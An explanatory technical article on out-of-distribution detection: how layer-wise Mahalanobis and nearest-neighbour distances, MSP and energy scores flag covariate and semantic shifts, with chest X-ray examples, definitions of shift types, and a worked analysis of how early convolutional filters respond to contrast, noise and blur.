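# Covariate shift, semantic shift and the network layers whose distances detect them

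## How a distance between activations becomes an anomaly detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution of the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A trained neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and answer, and an unusual input often produces activations far from those that the training data produced. A detector can use this distance without retraining the network, but someone has to choose the layer at which to measure it.

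A hospital has a classifier that learned to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines, and then it buys a different scanner. The patients and diseases stay the same, but the contrast and sharpness of the images change. This is a covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves their correct labels within the training classes. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, using a public collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained pneumonia classifiers on one manufacturer's images and tested them on another's, matching the two groups of patients by age and by how many had pneumonia. Average precision, which summarizes how well the classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it, fell substantially in one direction and rose when they swapped the manufacturers.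 So a new scanner can change the inputs without making the classifier less accurate at this ranking.

Some weeks later, a patient arrives with a disease that was not among the training labels. This is a semantic shift, in which an input's correct class was absent from training. The old scanner took the image, which is ordinary apart from the disease. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) found that classifiers trained on a few common diseases tend to label X-rays of other diseases "no disease".

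The change in scanner is usually expected to show in an early layer, close to the input, and the change in disease in a late layer, close to the output. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saw roughly this pattern in one network trained on small photographs, though no single layer was best for every kind of OOD input. Interpreting such results requires knowing which numbers a layer outputs and how a distance between them is used to flag an input as anomalous.

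### From an image to a point

A network is a chain of functions. Layer *l* computes its output from the output of the layer before it, $a_l = f_l(a_{l-1})$, where $a_0$ is the input. The numbers in $a_l$ are the layer's activations. The final classifier takes the activations of the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, and computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

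A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter responds strongly to a certain local pattern, such as an edge at some angle, and its outputs at all positions form a map called a channel. A layer with *M* channels on a grid of *D* by *D* positions therefore has $D^2M$ activations. Given an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions, or about 800,000 activations. Its last convolutional layer produces 512 channels of 7 by 7 positions, or about 25,000.

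Nobody wants to fit statistics in 800,000 dimensions, since a table of how every pair of activations varies together would have over 600 billion entries. The common way out is spatial pooling. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, who attached detectors to a chest X-ray classifier at every stage of the network, average each channel over all its positions:

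$$z_m = \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} h_{ijm}$$

where $h_{ijm}$ is the activation of channel *m* at position (*i*, *j*). Each image is now a single point *z*, with 64 coordinates at the first layer and 512 at the last.

Pooling discards where in the image something happened and dilutes the signal from anything small. If an unfamiliar object covers 1% of the positions and raises a channel by 5 there, the pooled value rises by only 0.05. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted grey squares onto X-rays, squares covering 10% of the image were easier to detect than squares covering 5%. This is consistent with dilution, though a larger square also hides more of the anatomy.

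### Means, covariances and the Mahalanobis distance

The detector starts as a record. An engineer runs every training image through the finished network and keeps its point *z* together with its label. Instead of carrying all these points around, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise them by one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

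$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class *c*, and *N* is the total number. The matrix Σ has the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of channels off the diagonal. Each point is first centred on its own class mean, so differences between class means do not add to these variances and covariances. Σ is therefore not the covariance of the whole dataset, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

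Anthony and Kamnitsas fit a separate covariance to each class instead. This follows the shape of each class more closely but needs more data. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that a class with fewer samples than dimensions does not yield a usable covariance matrix, and that pooling the samples of all classes can fix this. The problem arises easily with medical data. In one of the single-scanner test groups of Stammel and colleagues, 216 of 10,837 images showed pneumonia. If a covariance over 512 channels were fitted to those 216 images, the estimated variance would be exactly zero in more than half of all directions, and the formula below would divide by zero.

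For a new input with pooled activations *z*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$D^2(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so that high values mean familiar inputs. Without the minus sign, the distance is an anomaly score, which rises as the input becomes more unusual. Taking the square root does not change how one layer's score ranks inputs.

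Two dimensions are enough to see what $\Sigma^{-1}$ does. Suppose there is one class with mean (0, 0), the first channel has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two vary independently. The formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2}{4} + \frac{z_2^2}{0.25}$$

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each at an ordinary Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. If the training points followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 61% of them would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and only about one in 3,000 would have a larger one than (0, 2).

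When channels are correlated, the same division applies along the principal directions of the data, the axes along which the cloud of points is longest and shortest. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) stresses that this gives the largest weights to directions in which the training data hardly vary.

This is sensible as long as unusual inputs differ from the data along low-variance directions, but some don't. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of reddish skin lesions and tested whether detectors flagged images with pen marks on the skin. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, a measure explained below, was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black looks less like a lesion. The differences in ink colour lay mainly along high-variance directions of the activations,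 and removing those directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. On this account, black ink is like the point (2, 0), which the formula barely penalises.

### Nearest neighbours instead of a fitted shape

Lee and colleagues use the form of the classifier to justify describing each class by a mean and a covariance. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, because the term that is quadratic in *z* is the same for all classes and cancels. This leaves a linear score with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. They conclude that a softmax classifier's activations might be Gaussian. The argument doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because many other distributions lead to the same softmax. Their better evidence is that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, classified about as accurately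 as the network's own output.

Real activations do not fit a Gaussian well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard normality test on penultimate activations, and the test rejected normality. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes part of the poor fit to the lengths of the activation vectors, which do not vary as the fitted Gaussians imply. This mismatch degrades detection, so the paper rescales every vector to length one before fitting the means and the covariance.

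Sun and colleagues drop the fitted shape altogether. They keep the training points, rescale them and the new point to length one, and measure the distance to the *k*-th nearest training point:

$$r_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \tilde z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

where $\tilde z_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest of the rescaled training points. Using *k* larger than 1 keeps a single stray training image from making its whole neighbourhood look normal. Even without a covariance, the spread of the data still counts: in the two-dimensional case above, and leaving the rescaling aside, training points are plentiful around (2, 0) and almost absent around (0, 2). The cost is storage, plus a search through the stored points for every new input, though fast approximate search keeps this to milliseconds.

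Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on five OOD datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the neighbour distance wrongly accepted an average of 29% of the OOD images, and the Mahalanobis distance 38%. Which distance did better depended on the dataset. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of the photographs of house numbers, compared with 28% for the neighbour distance, but it accepted 84% of the pictures of places, compared with 48%.

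### Two scores that skip the distance

Papers usually compare distances with scores computed from the classifier's output. The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline, with a low value suggesting an unusual input. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), uses all the logits $f_c$. Its simplest form is $E = -\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, and a high value suggests an unusual input.

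The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be high even for meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. This happens partly because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so MSP loses information about the overall size of the logits, which energy keeps. In one pair of images from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

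### Setting the threshold and grading the detector

Detecting anomalies from a distance score requires a threshold. It is usually set using only ID data, by computing the score for many ordinary inputs and choosing the value that 95% of them fall below. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same procedure for neighbour distances, but lets the user choose the share to reject. Held-out images are safer for setting the threshold than training images, because the means and covariance were fitted to the training images, which makes their distances smaller than those of new images.

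The rule sets the false alarm rate in advance, but not the rate of missed anomalies. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day would get about 50 alarms daily even if none of the X-rays were anomalous.

Two numbers grade most detectors. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. (The name stands for "false positive rate" and is confusing here, since papers that use it count ID as the positive class.)

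Suppose 20 ordinary X-rays have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, …, 20, and five OOD ones score 12.5, 17.5, 19.5, 25 and 40. Pairing each OOD image with each ordinary one gives 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The OOD image has the higher score in 12 + 17 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 88 of them, so AUROC is 88%. If we accept every image scoring 19 or less, we accept 19 of the 20 ordinary images, or 95%, along with the two OOD images at 12.5 and 17.5, so FPR95 is 2/5 = 40%.

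Raising the 17.5 to 19.5 increases AUROC only slightly, to 90%, but halves FPR95 to 20%. Lowering the 12.5 to 2.5 instead reduces AUROC to 78% and leaves FPR95 at 40%. FPR95 depends on the scores near one cut-off, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking, so the two can also disagree in real experiments. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it against images of house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

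Some papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, report the complement of FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs caught at the same threshold. Converted to FPR95, their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers were 68% with MSP and 45% with the plain Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer. The figure fell to 8% only after they also changed every pixel value in the test image slightly, in the direction that shortens the distance, before measuring. Much of the improvement over MSP in that comparison came from changing the pixels.

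Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10 odd X-rays arrive among 1,000 ordinary ones, and the detector has a respectable FPR95 of 20%. It catches 8 of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven is genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when the two groups differ greatly in size, and reported precision and recall alongside it.

The scores have had mixed success on actual chest X-rays. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a range of detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance. Many adequately detected wrongly acquired images, such as a side view given to a classifier of frontal views. On correctly taken X-rays of unseen diseases, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials. Work by Shi and colleagues suggests that the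 activations do contain information about unseen diseases. They removed six diseases from a classifier's training set, then trained a second, small classifier on the first one's penultimate activations to detect those six, and it reached an AUROC of 87%. But the small classifier had labelled examples of those diseases, whereas Cao and colleagues tuned their detectors on one held-out condition and tested them on others. Without labelled examples to show which directions in the activations separate a new disease from a healthy chest, the Mahalanobis distance can weight directions only by the spread of the training data.

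## What counts as covariate shift, semantic shift, near and far

Statisticians and OOD researchers use "covariate shift" for different things. The same image can also count as either covariate shift (such as a new scanner) or semantic shift (such as an unseen disease), depending on which classes the classifier's builder had in mind.

### The statisticians' definition and the label-based one

A covariate is an input *x* from which a model predicts a label *y*. Covariate shift occurs when p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes between training and use while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) corrects for this when fitting the model by weighting each training example by $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that inputs more common in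 use than in training count for more. If patients over 70 account for 10% of the training X-rays but half of those the hospital takes now, each of their images gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With plenty of data and a correctly specified model, the unweighted fit is already optimal. Reweighting can't help with a kind of input that never occurred in training, because the ratio's denominator is zero.

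*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) later sorted covariate shift and related shifts into one scheme. Two frequent causes, according to *Dataset Shifts*, a summary of the types of shift, are biased selection of the training samples and an environment that changes after training, as with the hospital's new scanner.

OOD researchers look at the labels instead. For Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, a covariate shift involves only examples from the training classes. A semantic shift involves only examples from new classes, so the set of training labels and the set of test labels have no member in common:

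$$Y_{\text{train}} \cap Y_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

Take a classifier of dogs, cats and horses. A blurred dog is a covariate shift, and an okapi is a semantic shift.

Yang and colleagues also give the statisticians' formula for covariate shift, as if the two definitions agreed, but they conflict on the okapi. If *y* ranges over all species, p(y|x) has not changed, because a clear photograph of an okapi showed an okapi before the classifier existed and still does. Only p(x) has changed, from zero on okapi photographs to above zero, so the okapi is a covariate shift by the classical definition. The conflict comes from the set that *y* ranges over. If *y* may only be dog, cat or horse, p(y|x) has no sensible value for an okapi, and the training data cannot supply one because they contain no okapi photographs.

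The overlap is a general one. Since

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

a class whose frequency rises from zero adds its own images to p(x). *Machine Learning Q and AI* makes the same observation about label frequencies in general: when they change, the distribution of inputs usually changes too.

A third version is in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), which defines semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed. Under that formula the images stay the same and their labels change, as would happen if radiologists adopted a new criterion for pneumonia. A detector that reads only the images could never notice, because its scores would have exactly the same distribution as before. The experiments in the paper do not test such a case. They use photographs of classes absent from training, which is the okapi again. (There is even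 a definition by spatial frequency, in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), where covariate shift is a change in fine detail.)

The label-based definition best fits a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it leaves open whether the blurred dog is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as a subset of OOD inputs, and *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) has a category called "covariate-shifted OOD". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts the blurred dog as in-distribution (ID) because its label is a training class, and calls such images "covariate-shifted ID". *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues for this choice on the grounds that a classifier should generalise beyond its training distribution,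 and that rejecting every blurred dog contradicts that goal.

The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose can classify data as OOD that they want to count as ID. Under this definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of inputs and labels where the training distribution has practically none. If the training set contained no blurred photographs, blurred photographs with the label "dog" lie in such a region, so the definition makes them OOD, although the benchmark scores them as ID.

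A developer who wants a network to classify blurred dogs but reject okapis needs separate terms for covariate and semantic shift, because a training method can help with one and hurt with the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examined outlier exposure, which rewards a network for being uncertain about inputs far from its training data. In a ResNet-18, it improved the detection of most unseen classes but made the network worse at classifying covariate-shifted images.

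### Two axes and four cells

Wang and colleagues draw semantic shift along one axis and covariate shift along the other. For a pneumonia classifier, the resulting cells look like this:

| | Class present in training | Class absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar appearance** | Pneumonia, old scanner: ordinary ID | Unseen disease, old scanner: semantic shift only |
| **Changed appearance** | Pneumonia, new scanner: covariate-shifted ID | Unseen disease, new scanner: both shifts |

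Many standard tests use only the bottom right cell. Wang and colleagues point out that the classes and the appearance change together when the training images come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the OOD images come from Places, a collection of scenes. We can't tell from a high AUROC on such a test which change affected the score.

The same problem arises when a new class always comes with a new background. Suppose every training image shows an animal, such as a dog, on grass, and every image of an unseen species, such as a seal, shows it on ice. A detector that responds only to ice would appear to detect seals very well. Testing it on dogs on ice and seals on grass would reveal the problem. If the score rises for dogs on ice, the background is enough to raise it. Yang and colleagues warn that even hand-picked OOD datasets contain such hidden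 differences when their images come from different sources than the training images or were collected by a different procedure.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Yang and colleagues discuss a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles that is then shown a cat. This is a semantic shift, because "cat" was not a training label. But a boundary that separates dogs from vehicles also separates animals from vehicles, and nothing in the training data favours one reading over the other. If the "dog" class represents animals in general, the cat belongs to it and only looks different from its other members. They call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift.

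The right reading depends on what the label is for. A driver-assistance system that uses the label to mean "living thing on the road" should accept the cat, but a register of dog licences should not. Yang and colleagues assumed the broad reading when they built their own set of unseen classes. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to widen each training class to the most general category that still kept it apart from the others.

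Different names do not guarantee different classes either. An earlier OOD dataset for ImageNet classifiers contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is a training class. Violas look nearly identical to violins, and almost every picture labeled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is also a training class. Testing whether labels are disjoint therefore requires someone to check what the images show.

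A pacemaker in a chest X-ray is a distinct object, but it doesn't decide whether the patient has pneumonia. For a pneumonia classifier it is a nuisance, a property that does not affect the correct label, so its appearance in test images but not in training images is a covariate shift. For a classifier of implanted devices, a pacemaker absent from training would be a new class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case from ordinary photographs. A picture of an athlete in a T-shirt is labeled "athlete", which is absent from training, but it also shows a T-shirt, which is a training class. A single label cannot record both.

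Some corruptions remove all the information an image carries about its label. As an X-ray becomes more blurred, it is compatible with more diagnoses. Once it is uniformly grey, the best estimate of the patient's chance of having pneumonia is the rate among all patients, for example 2%. The patient's diagnosis has not changed, so a benchmark that goes by the recorded label would class the grey image as covariate-shifted ID and penalise a detector for rejecting it, even though a radiologist would ask for another X-ray.

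Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this by starting from the deployed model instead of the cause of the shift. Yang and colleagues describe work of this kind as treating an input as ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not. The grey X-ray is then OOD if the model misclassifies it, and every unseen disease is OOD. But an ordinary X-ray is also OOD if the model misclassifies it, and retraining the model can change whether an image counts as ID or OOD. This definition is useful for identifying the model's failures, but it doesn't describe how the inputs have changed.

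### New classes that leave the classifier's output unchanged

A classifier learns whatever separates its training classes, and a new class, such as the cat among dogs and vehicles, may differ from them only in other respects. *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple model.

Let the inputs of class *i* follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and the same spread in every direction. Long and colleagues define the Semantic Space as the set of all directions along which the class means differ:

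$$S = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The directions perpendicular to *S* form the Covariate Space *C*, in which all class means have the same coordinates. Both spaces depend on the task. For example, the background of a photograph belongs to *C* for an object classifier but not for a scene classifier.

If a linear softmax classifier is trained with the usual penalty on large weights, its output depends only on the input's position in *S*. Every class has the same mean and spread along *C*, so coordinates in *C* carry no information about the class. Weights on them only add noise to the logits, and the penalty shrinks those weights to zero. (The proof also assumes equally frequent classes and a condition on the signs of the weights.) If a new class has the same mean as a training class within *S*, the classifier's outputs for the two have identical distributions,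 however far apart the classes lie in *C*, so a detector that uses only those outputs can't separate them.

Long and colleagues checked this with four classes in four dimensions. The class means were (σ, σ, σ, σ), (σ, −σ, σ, σ), (−σ, σ, σ, σ) and (−σ, −σ, σ, σ), so the classes differ only in the first two coordinates. After training, the weights were about 1.19 in size on those coordinates and below 0.004 on the other two. A new class centred at (σ, σ, −σ, −σ) is 2.8σ from the nearest class mean, but MSP separated it from that class with an AUROC of 51%, which is chance. MSP reached an AUROC of 79% on another new class, centred at (0, σ, σ, σ), even though it is only σ from the nearest class mean.

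The result applies only to the classifier's output. An earlier layer that still contains the discarded coordinates could reveal the hidden class. A Mahalanobis distance on the four raw coordinates would detect it easily, since its squared distance from the nearest mean is 8σ², compared with σ² for the class that MSP did detect. Long and colleagues excluded detectors that might manipulate the features, because they considered that cheating on this dataset. Their corollary that the task is intractable for "any post-hoc OOD detection method" is too broad as worded, and their own remark beneath it restricts the claim to methods based on the classifier's output.

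A test of the argument on real images used the dog breeds in ImageNet, with 100 breeds for training and 26 held out as unseen classes. One ResNet-18 learned the 100 breeds as separate classes. Another learned them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. On the held-out breeds, the ten detectors had AUROCs between 61% and 75% when the training breeds were separate classes, and between 48% and 52% when they were merged.

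One of the ten was the nearest-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues, which is computed from the penultimate layer and scored 50%. So that distance found no usable information about the breed even in the last hidden layer, although the theorem does not cover hidden layers. The experiment did not include distances in earlier layers.

A detector can also miss information that the activations contain, as with the unseen diseases in Shi and colleagues' X-rays. The paper's later revision, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, checks for this with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples, as their second classifier does. On SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers, the best of ten detectors reached 77% and the probe reached 97%.

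The theory also predicts that a converged classifier ignores changes in nuisance properties, but this often fails on real images. The revision uses DomainNet, a collection with 350 kinds of object in six styles. Long and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 300 of the objects in five styles, then showed it the same objects in the sixth, which is a covariate shift by the label test. When the new style was Quickdraw, which consists of rough line drawings, accuracy dropped from 69% to 15%, and MSP separated the drawings from familiar styles with an AUROC of 80%. When it was clip art, accuracy fell only from 71% to 62%, and the AUROC was 53%.

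Long and colleagues conclude that the Quickdraw style must involve a large shift within the Semantic Space. This is hard to refute, because they do not measure that space independently for real images. If every detectable shift counts as semantic for the reason that it was detectable, the theory cannot be wrong. Their extension to nonlinear models suggests a better explanation. It bounds how strongly the output *f* can respond to a nuisance coordinate *c*:

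$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right| \le \frac{4\varepsilon}{p_m\,P\,K\,(b-a)^2}$$

Here ε is a bound on the training loss, *a* to *b* is the range of *c* under consideration, $p_m$ is a lower bound on the density of *c* in the training data over that range, *P* is the probability of the region, and *K* is a constant that depends on the loss. Halving the loss halves the bound. If training covered only half the range, the bound would be four times looser, other things being equal. Beyond the range that the training data cover, $p_m$ is zero and there is no bound, so a network that has never received a line drawing could respond to one in any way. The derivation requires independent inputs and a constant slope within the region, and Long and colleagues present it as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of deep networks.

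The number of classes, *k*, also matters because *S* has at most *k* − 1 dimensions. With two classes, such as dogs and vehicles, *S* is a single line, and a cat that projects to the same point on that line as a dog produces the same output. With many more classes than input dimensions, *S* may fill the entire space and leave no nuisance directions.

Long and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks count a class as OOD only if its mean lies some minimum distance from every training class within *S*. This seems fair for the dogs. A beagle shown to a classifier with one class for all dogs is still a dog, so by the label test it was never a semantic shift. The same rule would be troubling for an unseen disease, which may coincide with "no disease" along every direction the classifier uses. The benchmark would then exclude the disease as untestable, even though patients would still have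 it. The recommendation makes sense for comparing detectors, because they all score 50% on such a class, but it is a poor way to decide whether a classifier is safe to use.

### Three meanings of near and far

Researchers call unseen classes near-OOD when they are similar to the training classes and far-OOD when they are very different. Similarity can refer to the class, to the appearance of the image, or to how hard the image is to detect as OOD, and an image can be near in one sense and far in another. For a network trained on photographs of dog breeds, a photograph of an unseen breed is near in class and appearance. A charcoal sketch of that breed is near in class but far in appearance, and a photograph of ice cream is far in class but near in appearance.

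Zhang and colleagues define "near" and "far" differently for different training sets. For CIFAR-10, they group datasets by content. The near group contains other small photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The far images differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that detectors have mostly relied on the change in appearance, which works well for far-OOD data but fails when the data include near-OOD classes and covariate-shifted ID data.

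Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied to judge similarity by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore means "difficult" on ImageNet, and near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection there because of how the datasets were sorted.

Difficulty also depends on the detector. The revised paper by Long and colleagues reports AUROCs for one ImageNet classifier on a near-OOD dataset, NINCO, and two far-OOD datasets, Textures and iNaturalist, which contains wildlife photographs. With MSP, the AUROCs were 80% for NINCO, 83% for Textures and 88% for iNaturalist, so Textures was only slightly easier than the near-OOD set. With the nearest-neighbour distance, they were 80%, 96% and 84%, which made Textures by far the easiest of the three.

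The dog experiment separates class from appearance better than most. All of its pictures come from ImageNet, so a difference in source cannot explain the results, though backgrounds and shapes still vary with the object. In the revision, the network trained on 100 separate breeds gave an AUROC of 74% with MSP on unseen breeds and 95% on things other than dogs. Long and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a picture of ice cream has no breed features, which places it far from every breed.

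Rankings by difficulty are especially problematic when choosing which layer to measure. A ranking based on detectors that use the output or penultimate layer may not hold for distances in an early layer, where the charcoal sketch could be easier to detect than the ice cream.

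## Why early layers register style, corruption and sensor changes

A charcoal sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in its edges, colours and fine texture at almost every point. First-layer filters measure these local properties, so their average outputs tend to shift when the appearance of the whole image changes.

### What contrast, noise and blur do to one filter

At each position, a first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window. In ResNet-18 the window is 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 weights. With weights $w_i$, pixel values $x$ and no bias (a constant added to the sum), the response at position *p* is

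$$h_p = \sum_i w_i\,x_{p+i}$$

The feature statistics of a channel are the mean and standard deviation of its responses over all *P* positions in one image:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p h_p, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p (h_p-\mu)^2}$$

Spatial pooling keeps the mean and discards the standard deviation.

Suppose a new scanner multiplies every pixel value by a positive number *a*, which changes the contrast. Then *a* factors out of the sum, so each response becomes $a h_p$, the mean becomes $a\mu$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$.

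Now suppose the scanner adds independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to each pixel. The response gains an extra term, $\sum_i w_i n_{p+i}$, where *n* is the noise. Multiplying a noise value by $w_i$ multiplies its variance by $w_i^2$, and the variances of independent terms add up. Over a large image, then,

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 \approx \sigma^2 + s^2\sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

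while the mean stays about the same. Neither derivation requires trained weights, so the filters of an untrained network register these changes too.

The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. On a long row of pixels that repeats 10, 10, 50, 50, its responses repeat 0, 40, 0, −40, with mean 0 and variance 800. Networks usually pass such responses through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves 0, 40, 0, 0. The table shows the effects of halving the contrast, adding Gaussian noise of variance 100, and blurring the row by averaging each pixel with its neighbour.

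| Change to the row | Variance of responses | Mean after ReLU | Standard deviation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 10 | 17.3 |
| Half contrast | 200 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Noise | 1,000 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Blur | 400 | 10 | 10 |

Before the ReLU, the mean response is zero in all four rows, so a detector that used only that mean would miss every change. After the ReLU, the mean changes with contrast and noise but not with blur, which changes only the standard deviation. Adding the same brightness to every pixel shifts the filter's response by that amount times the sum of its weights. This filter's weights sum to zero, so its response stays the same, but a filter whose weights do not sum to zero would register the change.

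Whether a detector raises an alarm also depends on how much the training images differ from one another. Halving the contrast lowers the standard deviation of the raw responses from 28.3 to 14.1. This drop is almost five times the usual variation if the statistic typically varies by 3 between training images, but about equal to it if the statistic varies by 14. A training set with many contrast levels therefore makes a change of contrast hard to detect, even in the first layer.

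### Why a new object can leave the statistics almost unchanged

Cutting a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog into 16 equal squares and shuffling them breaks up the dog's shape. But a 7-by-7 window that lies inside one square contains the same pixels as before, so it gives the same response in a new place. If the window moves one pixel at a time, $(50/56)^2$, or about 80%, of its positions in each square lie entirely inside that square. The mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the positions, so these responses contribute exactly what they did before. The other 20% cross a seam, where shuffling may create edges that weren't in the photograph, so the statistics can change slightly.

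Like the shuffling, an unseen species can leave the first-layer statistics almost unchanged if its fur, outlines and background contain familiar edges in familiar proportions. The argument fails for a class with a new texture. A zebra would change the statistics of filters that respond to stripes, and new classes photographed with a different camera would change the statistics of many more filters. The argument also applies only to averages over the whole image. Units in later layers have much larger windows, so most of these windows would cross a seam left by the shuffling, and the units' responses could change.

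### Evidence from style transfer

Style transfer repaints one image in the manner of another. Gatys and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, start from white noise and adjust its pixels until certain statistics of a network's activations match those of a painting. For each layer they compute a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_{ip}\,h_{jp}$$

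Rearranging the positions doesn't change the sum, since it runs over all of them. The diagonal entries equal $P(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)$, so they combine each channel's mean and standard deviation. The other entries show which channels respond together.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, found that the channel means and variances are enough to carry a style. They pass a content image *x* and a style image *y* through the first few layers of a fixed network, VGG-19, and replace the statistics of *x* with those of *y*:

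$$\text{AdaIN}(x) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Suppose a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 4 for the content image, and mean 30 and standard deviation 2 for the style image. An activation of 14 then becomes 32. Both values are one standard deviation above their mean, so the spatial pattern is preserved. A second network then turns the altered activations back into a picture.

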